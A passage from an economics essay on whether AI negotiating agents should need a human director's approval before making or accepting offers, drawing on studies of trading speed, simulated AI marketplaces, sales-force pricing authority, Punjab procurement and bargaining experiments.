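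In these races, a slow trader often loses because someone accepts an offer that the trader no longer wants to make. An AI negotiator can have the same problem over hours or days. If the software firm's costs rise while a quote is open, waiting for permission to withdraw it could leave the firm with an unprofitable contract. Where the law allows, the firm could let its agent withdraw offers without approval, even if the agent needs approval to make them.

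A trader racing to place an order has no time to ask permission, so brokers rely on automatic checks. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a market-access rule in 2010 that requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before sending them. The checks must block orders that would exceed credit or capital limits, or whose price or size looks like a mistake. Software applies these limits, which people set in advance.

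Two years later, those checks were inadequate at the brokerage Knight Capital. Faulty software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate checks on its total exposure. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the fault, but the firm had not set these up as alerts, and employees generally did not read them. Knight had time to stop the software before trading began, but nobody knew that the emails called for action.

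Exchanges usually process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. To make speed matter less, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and execute them together at a single price. A trader who is 10 microseconds faster than a rival would then gain an advantage only if the news broke in the last 10 microseconds of the interval. With intervals of a tenth of a second, that is one case in 10,000. Otherwise, both orders would arrive before the interval ended, and the traders would have to compete on price.

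Aquilina and colleagues estimate that market designs that end these races would reduce the market's cost of liquidity, a measure of the cost of trading, by 17%. But an interval of a tenth of a second is too short to ask a person for approval. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders about every five seconds until 2020, which would also have been too short. An interval of an hour would allow referrals, but investors could then trade only once an hour.

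### AI buyers that take the first offer

Exchange rules reward speed, but in *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's market simulation, the advantage of speed came from the buyers themselves. Every simulated customer had a buying agent and every business had a selling agent. Buyers could search for businesses, send messages and pay, and sellers could reply with priced proposals. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The businesses included Mexican restaurants and contractors.

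A customer might want crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. If an order met every requirement, the customer's score was twice the average price minus the price paid. If it missed any, the customer lost the money paid. The researchers told buyers to find the cheapest business that met all the requirements, and the score included no penalty for taking longer.

Buyers nevertheless chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third, which produced the 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was smaller, about 4.5-fold, for GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors (60% against 13.3%). GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions.

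These figures show how much the order of arrival mattered, but not how often buyers passed over a better offer that came later. The researchers used three identical businesses in a related test of the order of search results. If the proposals were equally good too, the buyer lost nothing by taking the first one.

Indirect evidence suggests that haste did harm. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that longer lists led some buyers to contact unsuitable businesses, whose poor proposals then arrived first. But most models contacted only a few businesses regardless of the list's length, so the longer lists may simply have confused them.

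Nobody seems to have repeated the proposal test with the strongest models of late 2026. *PriceBench* tested newer models on a related question by showing them hotels side by side and then reversing the order. Five of its 28 models, all small ones with at most 8 billion parameters, picked the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23 gave at least some weight to the hotels' features, although one still picked the first hotel about 81% of the time. The leading models in Microsoft's simulation also showed little preference for businesses at the top of the search results. Capable models can evidently compare the offers they are shown, but the buyers of 2025 mostly failed to wait for the other offers to arrive.

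This looks more like a correctable fault in the buyers than a property of markets. A trader who stops racing on an exchange loses money for as long as the exchange keeps its rules, whereas an AI buyer that waits to compare proposals usually gains. If three sellers' prices are each equally likely to be anywhere from $90 to $110, a buyer who takes the first proposal pays $100 on average, and one who compares all three pays $95. The buyer's owner therefore has a reason to fix the fault and can do so without anyone else's cooperation.

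The researchers are less optimistic, because every model they tested had the bias. They suggest that it may reflect a deeper limitation in how current models handle decisions that unfold over time. Even if they are right, ordinary software could collect proposals until noon and then show them to the model together, much as an exchange would batch orders. A marketplace could do this for all its buyers. The right interval would depend on the withdrawal rate.

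A seller can't stop other people's buyers from taking the first proposal they receive, but it can send its own quickly. The software firm's agent could quote the list price at once, since that needs no approval, and ask the director only if the buyer pushes for more than 15% off. The buyer might accept the list price, in which case the director would never be asked to approve the 18% discount.

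## Do approval chains cost sellers sales and buyers money?

Firms had approval rules long before they had AI negotiators. Ghosh, Lafontaine and Lo describe how an industrial firm might let a salesperson take up to 10% off the list price without asking, but require a manager's approval for anything more. The software seller's 15% ceiling works the same way. Companies and public bodies have similar rules for what their staff buy, so there is some evidence on what happens when an organisation loosens them.

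In sales between businesses, sellers often consult colleagues before agreeing on a price. According to MIT News' *Why let your sales force influence product prices?*, earlier research found that firms adjusted prices after internal discussion in 70% to 80% of transactions in software, consulting and other industries. The earlier illustration assumed that an agent refers only 20% of offers. If it referred 70% and the other assumptions stayed the same, the firm would lose deals it wanted on 10.5% of offers rather than 3%. That is probably too high, because many business quotes stay open for weeks and far fewer than the assumed 30% would lapse. The 70% to 80% figure also covers only completed transactions, so it doesn't show how many deals were lost during the wait.

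### Two dealerships in India

The closest thing to a test of dropping approval comes from two vehicle dealerships in India. In *Effectiveness of Price Delegation*, Gangadhar followed them over five financial years and 15,746 vehicle sales. Both sold the same brand, and each was the brand's only dealership in its area. At first, salespeople at both needed a manager's approval for any discount. From the third year, one dealership let its salespeople give discounts without approval.

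That dealership gained about 36 sales a month relative to the other, after Gangadhar adjusted for the number of salespeople and their total salary. This was a gain of roughly a third on the 107 or so vehicles a month it had sold in the year before the change. Its gross profit rose by about 372,000 rupees (roughly $5,500) a month relative to the other dealership's, and its salespeople together earned about 73,000 rupees a month more in commissions and bonuses.

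However, besides changing the approval rule, the dealership began paying salespeople a commission on extras that customers bought with a vehicle, such as insurance, accessories and maintenance contracts. Salespeople had to fund discounts from this commission and could give only as much as they had earned that month. At the other dealership, the business paid for discounts and salespeople earned no commission on extras.

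If a salesperson has earned 5,000 rupees in commission and a customer wants 2,000 off, the salesperson can agree on the spot but keeps only 3,000. This gives salespeople a reason to sell more extras and to give a discount only when it is likely to win the sale. The dealership might have gained from this incentive even if its managers had always approved discounts within a minute. The commission seems to have changed how people worked. After the change, returning customers made about 53 fewer purchases of extras a year, probably because salespeople had already sold them with the vehicle.

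The timing of the gain also raises doubts about whether the wait was to blame.

| Financial year | Vehicles sold where approval ended in 2017 | Vehicles sold where approval continued |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 892 | 784 |
| 2016–17 | 1,288 | 1,133 |
| 2017–18 | 1,419 | 1,092 |
| 2018–19 | 3,343 | 1,281 |
| 2019–20 | 3,311 | 1,203 |

Before the change, sales at the two dealerships grew by almost the same percentage, which makes the comparison more believable. But although the wait for a manager disappeared as soon as the new rule began, sales rose by only 10% that year, then more than doubled the next. Salespeople may have needed time to adjust to the scheme, or something else may have happened in 2018.

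Without Gangadhar's adjustment for the number and pay of salespeople, the relative gain would be about 114 vehicles a month rather than 36, so most of the extra sales coincided with changes in staffing and pay. The adjustment is right unless the dealership hired more people because the scheme was working, in which case it removes part of the scheme's real effect.

Because there was only one dealership on each side of the comparison, a talented new manager or the closure of a nearby rival could have produced the same pattern, and no statistical test can rule that out. Gangadhar also did not measure how long approvals took, so how much waiting the new rule removed is unknown.

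Some of what it did remove would not matter to an AI negotiator. A salesperson who spends an hour persuading a manager can't serve another customer during that hour. Gangadhar cites a management handbook in which more than 80% of cases at one business were "exceptions" that marketing and sales had to negotiate between themselves. An AI agent can continue its other negotiations while it waits, so it loses only the customers who leave during the wait.

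### Discretion without a wait

Car loans can show the value of letting sellers negotiate prices in a setting where approval times have little effect. One US lender sold its loans only through car dealerships. For each customer it accepted, the lender gave the dealership an interest rate, and the dealership's finance manager negotiated the final rate with the customer, within limits. The dealership usually charged more than the lender's rate and kept the difference. In *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion*, Phillips, Şimşek and van Ryzin estimated that these adjustments raised profits by about 11% compared with the listed rates.

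To get this figure, the researchers had to estimate how customers respond to higher rates, which is hard to do from ordinary sales records. If finance managers quote higher rates to customers who seem keen, and those customers often accept anyway, the records make customers in general look less sensitive to price than they are. To correct their estimate, the researchers predicted the rate each customer would have received without negotiation and used the gap between that and the actual rate. They then tried the same method on an online lender that set all its rates centrally. The correction made no significant difference there, as expected if it captures the effect of negotiation.

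Phillips and colleagues also calculated that the lender's profits could have been up to 20% higher if it had taken the decision away from the dealerships and used its nationwide sales data to choose the most profitable rate for each loan. If the listed rates earned 100, the negotiated rates earned 111 and the best central rates could earn up to about 133. The lender never tried this, so the 20% is a prediction. Phillips also worked at Nomis Solutions, which sells pricing software to lenders.

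The two results are consistent, because local negotiators add a lot when headquarters has set its prices badly and, as Columbia Business School quotes Phillips as saying, much less when it has set them well. Until the 1960s, lenders also relied on local staff to judge whether a borrower was likely to repay, but central credit scoring proved better at it.

An AI negotiator could use both kinds of information, since it can apply a pricing model built from all the firm's past contracts and consider what this buyer has just written. A director would then have less to add, but might still know things in neither the contracts nor the conversation, such as a plan to stop selling the product next year.

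Firms can also lose sales by giving salespeople no discretion over price. In October 2024 a large Chinese carmaker fixed the price of one model at 99,800 yuan, while the same salespeople kept haggling over every other model. *Selling the Haggle* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated that sales of the fixed-price model fell by 11.8% over the following month and the dealers' total sales by 8.5%. Sales fell even at the 79% of dealers where the fixed price was below the average price customers had been paying.

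A fixed price needs no approval, so if delay had been the main thing putting customers off, sales should have risen. Li and colleagues think the salespeople had lost their best way of closing a deal. Their pay depended on closing deals, so they steered customers towards models on which they could still bargain. The likelihood that a salesperson would bring up other models rose by 5.4 percentage points more at dealerships that had relied most on haggling than at other dealerships.

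An AI agent that earns nothing from a sale would have no such reason to change the subject. But some of the lost customers may have been willing to buy only at a steep discount, and Li and colleagues could not fully separate the two explanations. An agent that could not lower the price would lose those customers however quickly it answered.

### Why a firm may want its salespeople to ask

Some evidence suggests that firms do better when they give salespeople little authority over prices. In the late 1970s, Stephenson, Cron and Frazier surveyed 108 wholesalers of medical supplies and equipment. About 29% of the firms did not let salespeople give discounts, 48% let them discount up to a limit, and 23% let them charge any price. The firms that gave the least authority had the highest gross margins and a similar advantage in net profit, according to Joseph's *On the Optimality of Delegating Pricing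 Authority to the Sales Force*.

The result was surprising because these salespeople earned a share of the gross margin, so a needless discount cost them money too. But a survey like this can't show what caused what. A wholesaler with poor products or aggressive rivals may have to let its salespeople cut prices, and its profits would be low in any case.

Joseph's explanation is that salespeople who can always cut the price have less reason to look for customers who would pay more. In an example of his model with invented dollar amounts, good prospects would pay anywhere from $800 to $1,800, ordinary ones would pay anywhere from nothing to $1,000, and the salesperson can tell what each customer would pay and charges exactly that. A good prospect brings in $1,300 on average and an ordinary one $500, so finding a good prospect instead of an ordinary one is worth $800.

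Now the firm forbids any price below $800. Only a fifth of the ordinary customers can still buy, and they pay $900 on average, so the firm receives an average of $180 for each ordinary customer the salesperson visits. Finding a good prospect is now worth $1,120, so the salesperson, who earns a percentage, will search harder. But the firm also gives up $320 for every ordinary customer the salesperson visits. The firm therefore gains from the limit only if the extra effort finds enough good prospects. Joseph found conditions in which each policy was better.

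This argument matters less for an AI agent, which doesn't tire of looking for customers. But an agent trained mainly to reach agreements might still offer a discount when a better explanation of the product would have been enough.

*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) estimates that mispriced deals cost a leading vendor of business software 6% to 8% of its revenue. The vendor's commission rates rose as a salesperson sold more, so the commission on a deal depended on the quarter in which it closed. Salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in the quarters when closing a deal paid them the most.

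Supplying software to one more customer costs little, so almost all of that lost revenue is lost profit. The loss is also larger than the 3% of offers that the firm in the earlier illustration lost by asking for approval. But the commission scheme caused it, and a manager with a quarterly target might have approved the same discounts. An AI agent earns no commission, so it has no reason to prefer closing a deal in one quarter over another unless its instructions include a quarterly sales target. A firm that buys its negotiating agent from another company should also check whether that company charges a fee for each completed deal, because it would then benefit from an agent that concedes easily.

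In *Why Do Salespeople Spend So Much Time Lobbying for Low Prices?*, Simester and Zhang (2014) studied how salespeople argue with their own firm for permission to charge less. About 72% of executives in their survey agreed that salespeople want to charge prices that are too low. A firm that simply asked its salespeople whether a customer needed a discount would therefore hear yes too often. Simester and Zhang argue that the firm can get more honest answers by making the request process difficult.

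Suppose a salesperson earns $5,000 for closing a deal, and arguing for a discount takes a day in which they could have earned $500 elsewhere. If the discount would raise the chance of a sale from 30% to 60%, it is worth $1,500 to the salesperson, who will ask for it. If it would raise the chance only from 90% to 95%, it is worth $250, and the salesperson will try to sell at the list price instead. The manager can therefore take a request as a sign that the customer is hard to win. Some firms also demand evidence, such as proof that the customer is considering a rival's product, which is easier to provide when the discount is needed.

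This benefit mostly disappears when the negotiator is an AI. An agent loses nothing by writing a hundred discount requests in a minute, so the director has to read them all but no longer learns much about the customer from each one. Making the agent wait does not make its requests more honest. Demanding evidence still works, because the agent can attach the buyer's message about a competing quote, although buyers sometimes invent these quotes.

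### When wider authority pays

Other surveys have found the opposite of Stephenson, Cron and Frazier's result. *Delegation of pricing authority to the sales force* (Frenzen, Hansen and colleagues, 2010) studied 181 German companies that made industrial machinery and electrical equipment. Those that gave their salespeople more authority over prices performed better, especially in uncertain markets and where salespeople knew more about customers than their managers did.

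Both surveys could be right about their own industries. A medical wholesaler sells many of the same goods to many customers, so its head office can learn what those goods are worth. A machine builder may design each order for one factory, and the salesperson who has visited the factory knows most about it. But the German survey has the same weakness as the older one, since a company that is doing well may be more willing to trust its sales staff. The German survey also relies on the roughly one in five companies that replied.

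Giving salespeople a moderate amount of pricing authority may be best. Homburg, Jensen and Hahn (2012) surveyed 124 German business-to-business firms for *How to Organize Pricing?*. According to Phillips and colleagues' summary, profitability rose and then fell as firms gave salespeople more pricing authority. More recent work by Homburg, Junker and Lanzrath draws on 52 expert interviews, a survey of 306 sales managers and simulated decisions. According to the University of Mannheim's *The delegation of pricing authority to business-to-business sales teams*, the benefit of delegating pricing authority depends on how much authority salespeople get, how far the firm tailors it to the individual, how strongly employees identify with the company and how involved top management is in pricing.

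A firm can easily tailor authority to an AI agent as it would to an individual employee, giving the agent a wide mandate for one product and a narrow one for another. Company loyalty is harder to apply to an agent, which has no career there, so the firm has to judge it by tests and past decisions instead.

The main argument for giving salespeople authority over prices is that they know things headquarters does not. But Mishra and Prasad (2004), in *Centralized Pricing Versus Delegating Pricing to the Salesforce Under Information Asymmetry*, showed that a firm can sometimes design a pay contract that leads salespeople to reveal what they know, so that headquarters can set the price itself and do at least as well as if it had delegated. Their proof applies when the salesperson has the information before signing the contract.

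A firm with an AI negotiator doesn't need such a contract, because it can record everything the buyer tells the agent, and the director can read that record. A human salesperson might learn over lunch that the buyer's budget runs out in June and never write it down. Evidence that human salespeople need authority to use their knowledge is therefore a weak argument for giving an AI agent the same authority. The stronger argument is that the offer may be gone before the director has finished reading the conversation.

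### Slow approvals in Punjab

There is much better evidence on buyers' approval rules. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment, run with the government of Punjab in Pakistan, involving 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. The officers bought everyday goods, such as printer paper, pens, soap and light bulbs, for offices in health, higher education, agriculture and public works.

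Normally an officer receives a request from a colleague, collects quotes from suppliers and chooses one. For most of these purchases the officer needs three quotes and must take the cheapest. After the supplier delivers the goods, the officer sends the paperwork to a monitor, the district office of the Accountant General. The monitor either issues a cheque for the supplier or demands more documents, in which case the supplier goes unpaid while the officer looks for them.

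The researchers randomly divided the officers into four groups. The control group carried on as before. Officers in the autonomy group received 100,000 rupees in cash (about $1,000), around a tenth of an average budget. They could spend this money without the monitor's prior approval. They also got an official checklist of the documents the monitor could require for their other purchases. In the bonus group, a committee ranked officers by the value for money they achieved, and the top three quarters earned bonuses of between half a month's and two months' salary. The last group had both the autonomy and the bonuses.

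The experiment lasted two years, and autonomy was introduced only in the second. Officers entered the details of every purchase in an online system, and the researchers visited offices at random to check the entries. The records covered 21,503 purchases of 25 kinds of goods, in enough detail to compare the prices different officers paid for the same thing.

Autonomy alone lowered prices by 8% to 9%. Autonomy and bonuses together lowered them by 7% to 9%, depending on how the researchers adjusted for the type of goods. Bonuses alone lowered them by only about 2% to 3%, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. Officers with autonomy showed no sign of buying worse goods or different amounts. The savings in the autonomy group alone would have paid to run five schools.

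To test whether slow monitors were responsible, the researchers measured the share of each district's approvals that came in June, the last month of the financial year. Offices lose any budget they have not spent by the end of June, so a monitor who leaves many approvals until then is delaying officers for as long as possible. In districts where fewer than 22% of approvals came in June, autonomy made no difference to prices. Above that level, it lowered them by about 13% on average. The largest effect, in districts with the slowest monitors, is given as 20% in the paper's introduction but 15% in its conclusion.

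Bonuses had the opposite pattern, lowering prices where monitors were prompt but having no effect where at least about 48% of approvals came in June. Officers had little control over what suppliers charged when those suppliers were all waiting for the monitor.

The link with slow monitors is less certain than the average effect. The researchers decided to look for it only after the experiment had begun, and they took the 22% and 48% thresholds from the results. They also could not assign monitors to districts at random, so districts with slow monitors may differ in other ways. But the link held when the researchers allowed for officers who submitted their paperwork late. Autonomy also reduced very long delays, but only in districts with slow monitors.

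In Punjab, approval came after delivery and before payment. The officers already had the goods, so a slow monitor could not make them lose an offer they had accepted. Instead, the government paid higher prices because of the delay. Some suppliers may also have refused to quote to an office that paid late, but those lost offers would not appear in any record.

A firm can create the same cost with an AI purchasing agent. Suppose the agent accepts suppliers' offers within seconds, and every invoice then waits two months for a manager to approve it. The firm loses no deals to expired offers, and its negotiation records look excellent, but its suppliers learn that it pays late and raise their prices.

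### Where the 9% came from

Late payment explains only part of the price difference. The cash covered about a tenth of an officer's budget. If faster payment on that tenth accounted for all the savings, suppliers must previously have been adding about 85% to those prices to cover a six-month wait. Bandiera and colleagues calculate that this corresponds to interest of 242% a year, far above market rates.

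Their calculation leaves out any time the checklist saved on the other nine tenths of purchases. If the checklist had saved six months on every purchase, interest of about 19% a year would have explained the fall in prices. The checklist can't have saved that much, since autonomy mainly made the longest delays rarer, but late payment probably mattered more than the 242% suggests.

Much of the rest seems to have come from the officers' own work. Those with autonomy spent 16% more time on procurement and less of it negotiating with the monitor. They also cared less about finding suppliers who could offer credit or help get approvals through, so they could choose suppliers for their goods and prices. The researchers estimate that the extra time accounts for 62% of the price fall in districts with slow monitors.

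Some monitors may have delayed approvals because they were inefficient, and others because they wanted a bribe. Bandiera and colleagues use a simple model to show when a monitor is worth having. Officers and monitors in the model can each be good or bad, where "bad" means lazy or corrupt. The table shows the prices the researchers chose to illustrate the model, for goods that cost at least 100.

| | Good monitor | Bad monitor | No monitor |
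|---|---|---|---|
| **Good officer** | 100 | 135 | 100 |
| **Bad officer** | 113 | 138 | 123 |

A good monitor saves 10 by restraining a bad officer. A bad monitor adds 35 to a good officer's price and 15 to a bad officer's. If half of the officers are bad, the average price without monitors is 111.5, and adding monitors lowers it only if fewer than one monitor in six is bad. The threshold depends on the invented prices, but it shows that an approver has to be considerably better than the person they supervise to be worth having.

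The director of the software firm probably doesn't take bribes, but may be careless or may reject a good discount to make a regional average look better. The 9% is therefore a poor estimate of what approval costs an ordinary company. The same rule was harmless with a prompt approver and expensive with a slow one, and that finding does apply to ordinary companies.

Organisations often keep approval rules because they fear one scandalous purchase more than many slightly overpriced ones. In Punjab, officers said that incomplete paperwork would hurt their careers more than overpaying would. But there was no sign that autonomy led to more purchases at extremely high prices. If anything, it lowered the highest prices too. However, the sums were small, and the officers knew their spending would be checked because auditors still examined the cash purchases after the end of the year. The result supports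 giving an AI agent authority over cheap, standard goods, as Walmart does, more than letting one sign a three-year contract.

### Time, knowledge and incentives

When an organisation lets its negotiators act without asking, deals can move faster, negotiators can use knowledge that their manager lacks, and the people involved can have different reasons to hold out or give way. Because these changes can happen together, the case for giving an AI agent more authority to save time depends on how much of the benefit comes from speed.

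| What changed | Waiting | Use of local knowledge | Incentives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian dealership ended approval of discounts (Gangadhar) | less | more | new commission, and salespeople paid for discounts | about 36 more sales a month |
| Punjab officers gained autonomy (Bandiera and colleagues) | less | more | monitors lost power over officers | prices 8% to 9% lower |
| Car dealers adjusted loan rates (Phillips and colleagues) | not measured | more | dealers usually kept the difference | profits about 11% higher |
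| Carmaker fixed one model's price (Li and colleagues) | not measured | less | salespeople preferred to sell other models | sales of the model 11.8% lower |
| Software salespeople timed their discounts (Larkin) | not measured | not measured | commission depended on the quarter | 6% to 8% of revenue lost |

The dealership and the Punjab officers are the only cases in which waiting clearly fell, and in both, knowledge and incentives also changed. The car loans and the fixed-price model suggest that discretion can be worth around a tenth of profits or sales for reasons that have little to do with speed. It would therefore be a mistake to credit all of the dealership's gain or Punjab's savings to shorter waits.

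None of these studies compares how long approvals took with how many deals the firm won. A simple comparison using a company's own sales records would have the same weakness as the eBay comparison. It would overstate the harm from slow approvals if directors reply fastest when a deal is nearly done, and understate it if they reply fastest when a customer is threatening to leave.

Companies that sell approval software often advertise that their customers approved discounts faster and won more business. These figures are weak evidence because a firm that installs the software usually rewrites its discount rules and retrains its staff at about the same time, and because the vendor chooses which customers to write about.

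A firm with AI negotiators could measure the effect of waiting much more cleanly, because it can give every agent the same instructions and pay none of them commission. It would randomly send half of the agents' requests to a director on call and half to the usual queue, with the same standards for approval in each. Any difference in the deals closed would come from the wait. If the firm also let some agents, chosen at random, go to 20% without asking, comparing their profits with those of the agents whose director was on call would show how much the director's judgement is worth when it arrives almost at once.

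## When does a pause lead to a better deal?

A director on call can judge a deal almost immediately, but waiting can sometimes help. A person with longer to think may decide better, and an agent that can't say yes at once may be harder to pressure. These benefits have different causes, so a firm can have one without the other.

### Deciding in a hurry

Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne (1998) found that hurried negotiators conceded more, cooperated more and were more likely to reach agreement, which seems to favour hurrying. Time pressure affected their tactics more when the deadline was near or the negotiation was simple, and less when the other side was tough and inflexible.

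*Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation* (Druckman, 1993) combined the results of more than 70 bargaining experiments and expressed each effect as a correlation, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. In individual studies, the correlation between time pressure and making concessions ranged from 0.27 to 0.54.

More deals aren't always better for the principal, since the easiest way to get a deal is to give in. If a director concedes 20% at 3:55 when the buyer would have settled for 17%, the firm gets the deal but loses $9,000 over three years.

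Hurrying can also prevent agreement. Carnevale and Lawler (1986), in *Time Pressure and the Development of Integrative Agreements in Bilateral Negotiations*, studied talks in which both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues. A short time limit led to failed talks and poor results only when the negotiators were focused on their own gain. Under time pressure, these negotiators became more competitive and told each other less. Cooperative negotiators did well whether or not time was short.

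De Dreu (2003), in *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation*, reports that hurried negotiators relied more on stereotypes about their opponent. In a separate experiment, they were less likely to give up the mistaken belief that one side's gain had to be the other's loss, so they missed deals that would have been better for both sides.

Suppose the software buyer's staff need training that would cost $12,000 elsewhere, and the firm can provide it for $3,000. If the buyer accepts 15% off and free training instead of 18% off, it gives up $9,000 and saves $12,000. The firm keeps the $9,000 and spends $3,000, so both are better off. But somebody has to ask about training to find this deal, and a director with only five minutes left will probably argue about the discount instead.

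An AI agent doesn't need an afternoon to look for trades like this, since it could ask the buyer about training at 2:05. The experiments used human negotiators, so they are better evidence about the director than about the agent. In the earlier illustration, if a director who would otherwise catch every bad deal caught only half of them when rushed, the firm would lose half the benefit of asking the director.

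How people use a pause may matter as much as its length. In Druckman's analysis, negotiators who had prepared a strategy, usually with their own side, conceded less than those who had studied the issues. The correlation was 0.39, the joint highest of the eight factors. The preparation came before the talks, so the result applies only loosely to a break in the middle. Still, a director who plans tactics with the sales team during the wait may concede less than one who reads the customer's file.

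### Cooling off after a bad offer

A pause may also help people who are angry about an offer. In the ultimatum game, refusing a low offer means getting nothing, yet people often refuse. Two research teams tested whether people would still refuse after a break.

Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 students in Maastricht play in pairs for €10. Every responder saw the offer right away. Half answered immediately, and the other half first spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire. The questionnaires asked about favourite colours, social justice or puzzles, but the topic made no difference.

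In *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008) ran a larger online experiment with 1,250 people. Proposers could offer an equal split of ten units or keep eight and offer two. Responders accepted or rejected the offer, then learned that they could change their answer 24 hours later. Some pairs played for cash at €1 a unit. Others played for lottery tickets worth €1 each on average, with six prizes of €500. The researchers used the lottery to simulate high stakes at low cost.

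| Experiment | Offer out of 10 | Accepted without a pause | Accepted after a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimm and Mengel, 10 minutes | 1 | 0% | 66% |
| Grimm and Mengel, 10 minutes | 2 | 16% | 75% |
| Oechssler and colleagues, 24 hours, lottery | 2 | 72% | 79% |
| Oechssler and colleagues, 24 hours, cash | 2 | 57% | 61% |

A ten-minute questionnaire apparently had a much larger effect than a night's sleep. One likely reason is that the people in the online experiment had already given an answer, which Oechssler and colleagues note they may have been reluctant to reverse, while Grimm and Mengel's students had not yet answered. Grimm and Mengel's experiment was also small, with 42 responders in each group and only some of them receiving low offers, so the true effect could be much smaller than the one in the table.

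The lottery result is weaker than its p-value of 0.029 suggests, because the researchers tested only for a fall in refusals. Eleven people switched from refusing to accepting, and three switched the other way. A test for a change in either direction gives a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The abstract of the published version, *Cooling Off in Negotiations* (2015), still reports the fall, but no longer as significant.

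Oechssler and colleagues concluded that cooling off works when stakes are high, but the evidence that stakes matter is thin. Of the people who had refused, 11 out of 31 changed their minds in the high-stakes lottery and 9 out of 40 in the cash game, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

An agent that asks its principal before answering an offer matches the setup of Grimm and Mengel's experiment more closely than one that answers first. If the agent refuses the 18% offer and then asks the director, the director has to reverse a refusal, which people may be reluctant to do.

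A delay may also encourage lower offers, though. Grimm and Mengel's proposers knew about the delay and made somewhat lower offers, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Given how people responded, proposers earned the most from a very low offer when there was a delay and from an equal split when there wasn't. A buyer who learns that the firm always waits and then accepts an insulting offer has a reason to make more of them. A principal who deals with the same buyer every year may do better by staying angry enough to reject such offers.

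The pause also has to give the person who decides time to reflect, and most of a referral delay does not. In the software example, the buyer waits 95 minutes, but the director thinks about the offer for only the last few. However, the director has not sat through the haggling and may be less annoyed than a salesperson would be.

### How a limit can win better terms

Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a negotiator who cannot concede may do better than one who can. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party and will lose $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Even a $17,000 price would now cost the buyer $22,000 in total, so the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

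Schelling pointed out that an agent can serve the same purpose as the bet. If the principal gives the agent instructions that are hard to change, and the other side can see this, arguing with the agent is pointless. A mandate works this way if the buyer believes it is real.

The table applies the idea to the software firm, which would accept $80,000 a year. It assumes that four kinds of buyer are equally likely and that the two sides normally split the difference between the firm's minimum and the buyer's maximum. The firm then gives its agent a fixed limit of $85,000, the 15% ceiling, and every buyer believes it.

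| Most the buyer would pay | Price without a limit | Firm's surplus | Price with the limit | Firm's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $82,000 | $81,000 | $1,000 | no deal | $0 |
| $84,000 | $82,000 | $2,000 | no deal | $0 |
| $86,000 | $83,000 | $3,000 | $85,000 | $5,000 |
| $88,000 | $84,000 | $4,000 | $85,000 | $5,000 |
| **Average** | | **$2,500** | | **$2,500** |

With a buyer who would pay $88,000, the limit raises the price from $84,000 to $85,000, and the firm gains $1,000 a year. With a buyer who would pay $84,000, the same limit prevents a deal that both sides wanted. On average, the firm in this example earns the same with the limit as without it, but it closes half as many contracts, and the buyers' average surplus falls from $2,500 to $1,000. If the firm knew that most of its customers could pay more than $85,000, the limit would be profitable.

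Haller and Holden (1997), in *Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power*, analyse how a group can likewise win better terms when it has to ratify what its negotiator agrees. Suppose three union members would vote for pay rises of at least 2%, 3% and 5% respectively. A 3% offer would pass by simple majority, but a unanimous vote would take 5%. Requiring unanimity therefore raises the lowest offer that can pass, which can help the union if the employer can afford 6% but rules out a deal if the employer can afford only 4%.

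This works only if the other side knows about the limit. Announcing a limit is different from disclosing the reservation value, which Liu found harmed AI agents' principals. Those agents revealed the worst terms their principals would take, whereas Schelling's buyer announces a limit that is much better than that. The software firm might likewise benefit from telling the buyer about the 15%, but revealing the 20% would be expensive.

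The 15% limit is less convincing if the agent can ask the director to change it. Once the agent says "I'll check", the buyer knows the limit can move and has a reason to keep pushing, so a flat refusal would be stronger. Buyers may also doubt any limit on an AI agent, because the firm can rewrite the agent's instructions in a few seconds. A published discount policy is more believable, since other customers would notice an exception and demand the same.

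The tactic also causes trouble when both sides use it. If the buyer's AI agent isn't allowed to pay more than $83,000, the two agents can't agree, even if the buyer would pay $86,000 and the firm would accept $80,000. Agents that present flexible preferences as fixed can cause the same impasse by accident.

Stubbornness can also distort decisions made before the talks. Pei and Vairo (2022) model a seller who decides whether to adopt a technology that lowers production costs, then bargains with a buyer. Each can build a reputation for obstinacy by repeating the same price. Wanting such reputations can lead the seller to adopt the technology less often than is efficient, but only when agreement takes a long time.

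### Answering to other people

A director who approves a discount may have to explain it at the next sales meeting. Klimoski and Ash studied this kind of pressure in *Accountability and Negotiation Behavior* (1974), an early experiment on people who bargain for a group. Later experiments often found that such representatives bargained harder and had more trouble reaching agreement.

O'Connor (1997), in *Groups and solos in context*, found the same for people who negotiated alone. Team members shared the pressure, so each felt little responsibility for the result. A director who signs off a discount alone may therefore be tougher than a committee.

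Representing a group has a modest overall effect on how people bargain. Druckman found an average correlation of only 0.24 between representing a group and refusing to give ground, although some psychologists had argued that representing a group was the main cause of competitive bargaining. The average rises to 0.30 without one experiment, by Ben-Yoav and Pruitt, in which representatives gave more ground than people bargaining for themselves. Representatives may be less willing to compromise when their teammates are watching or when they answer to a superior.

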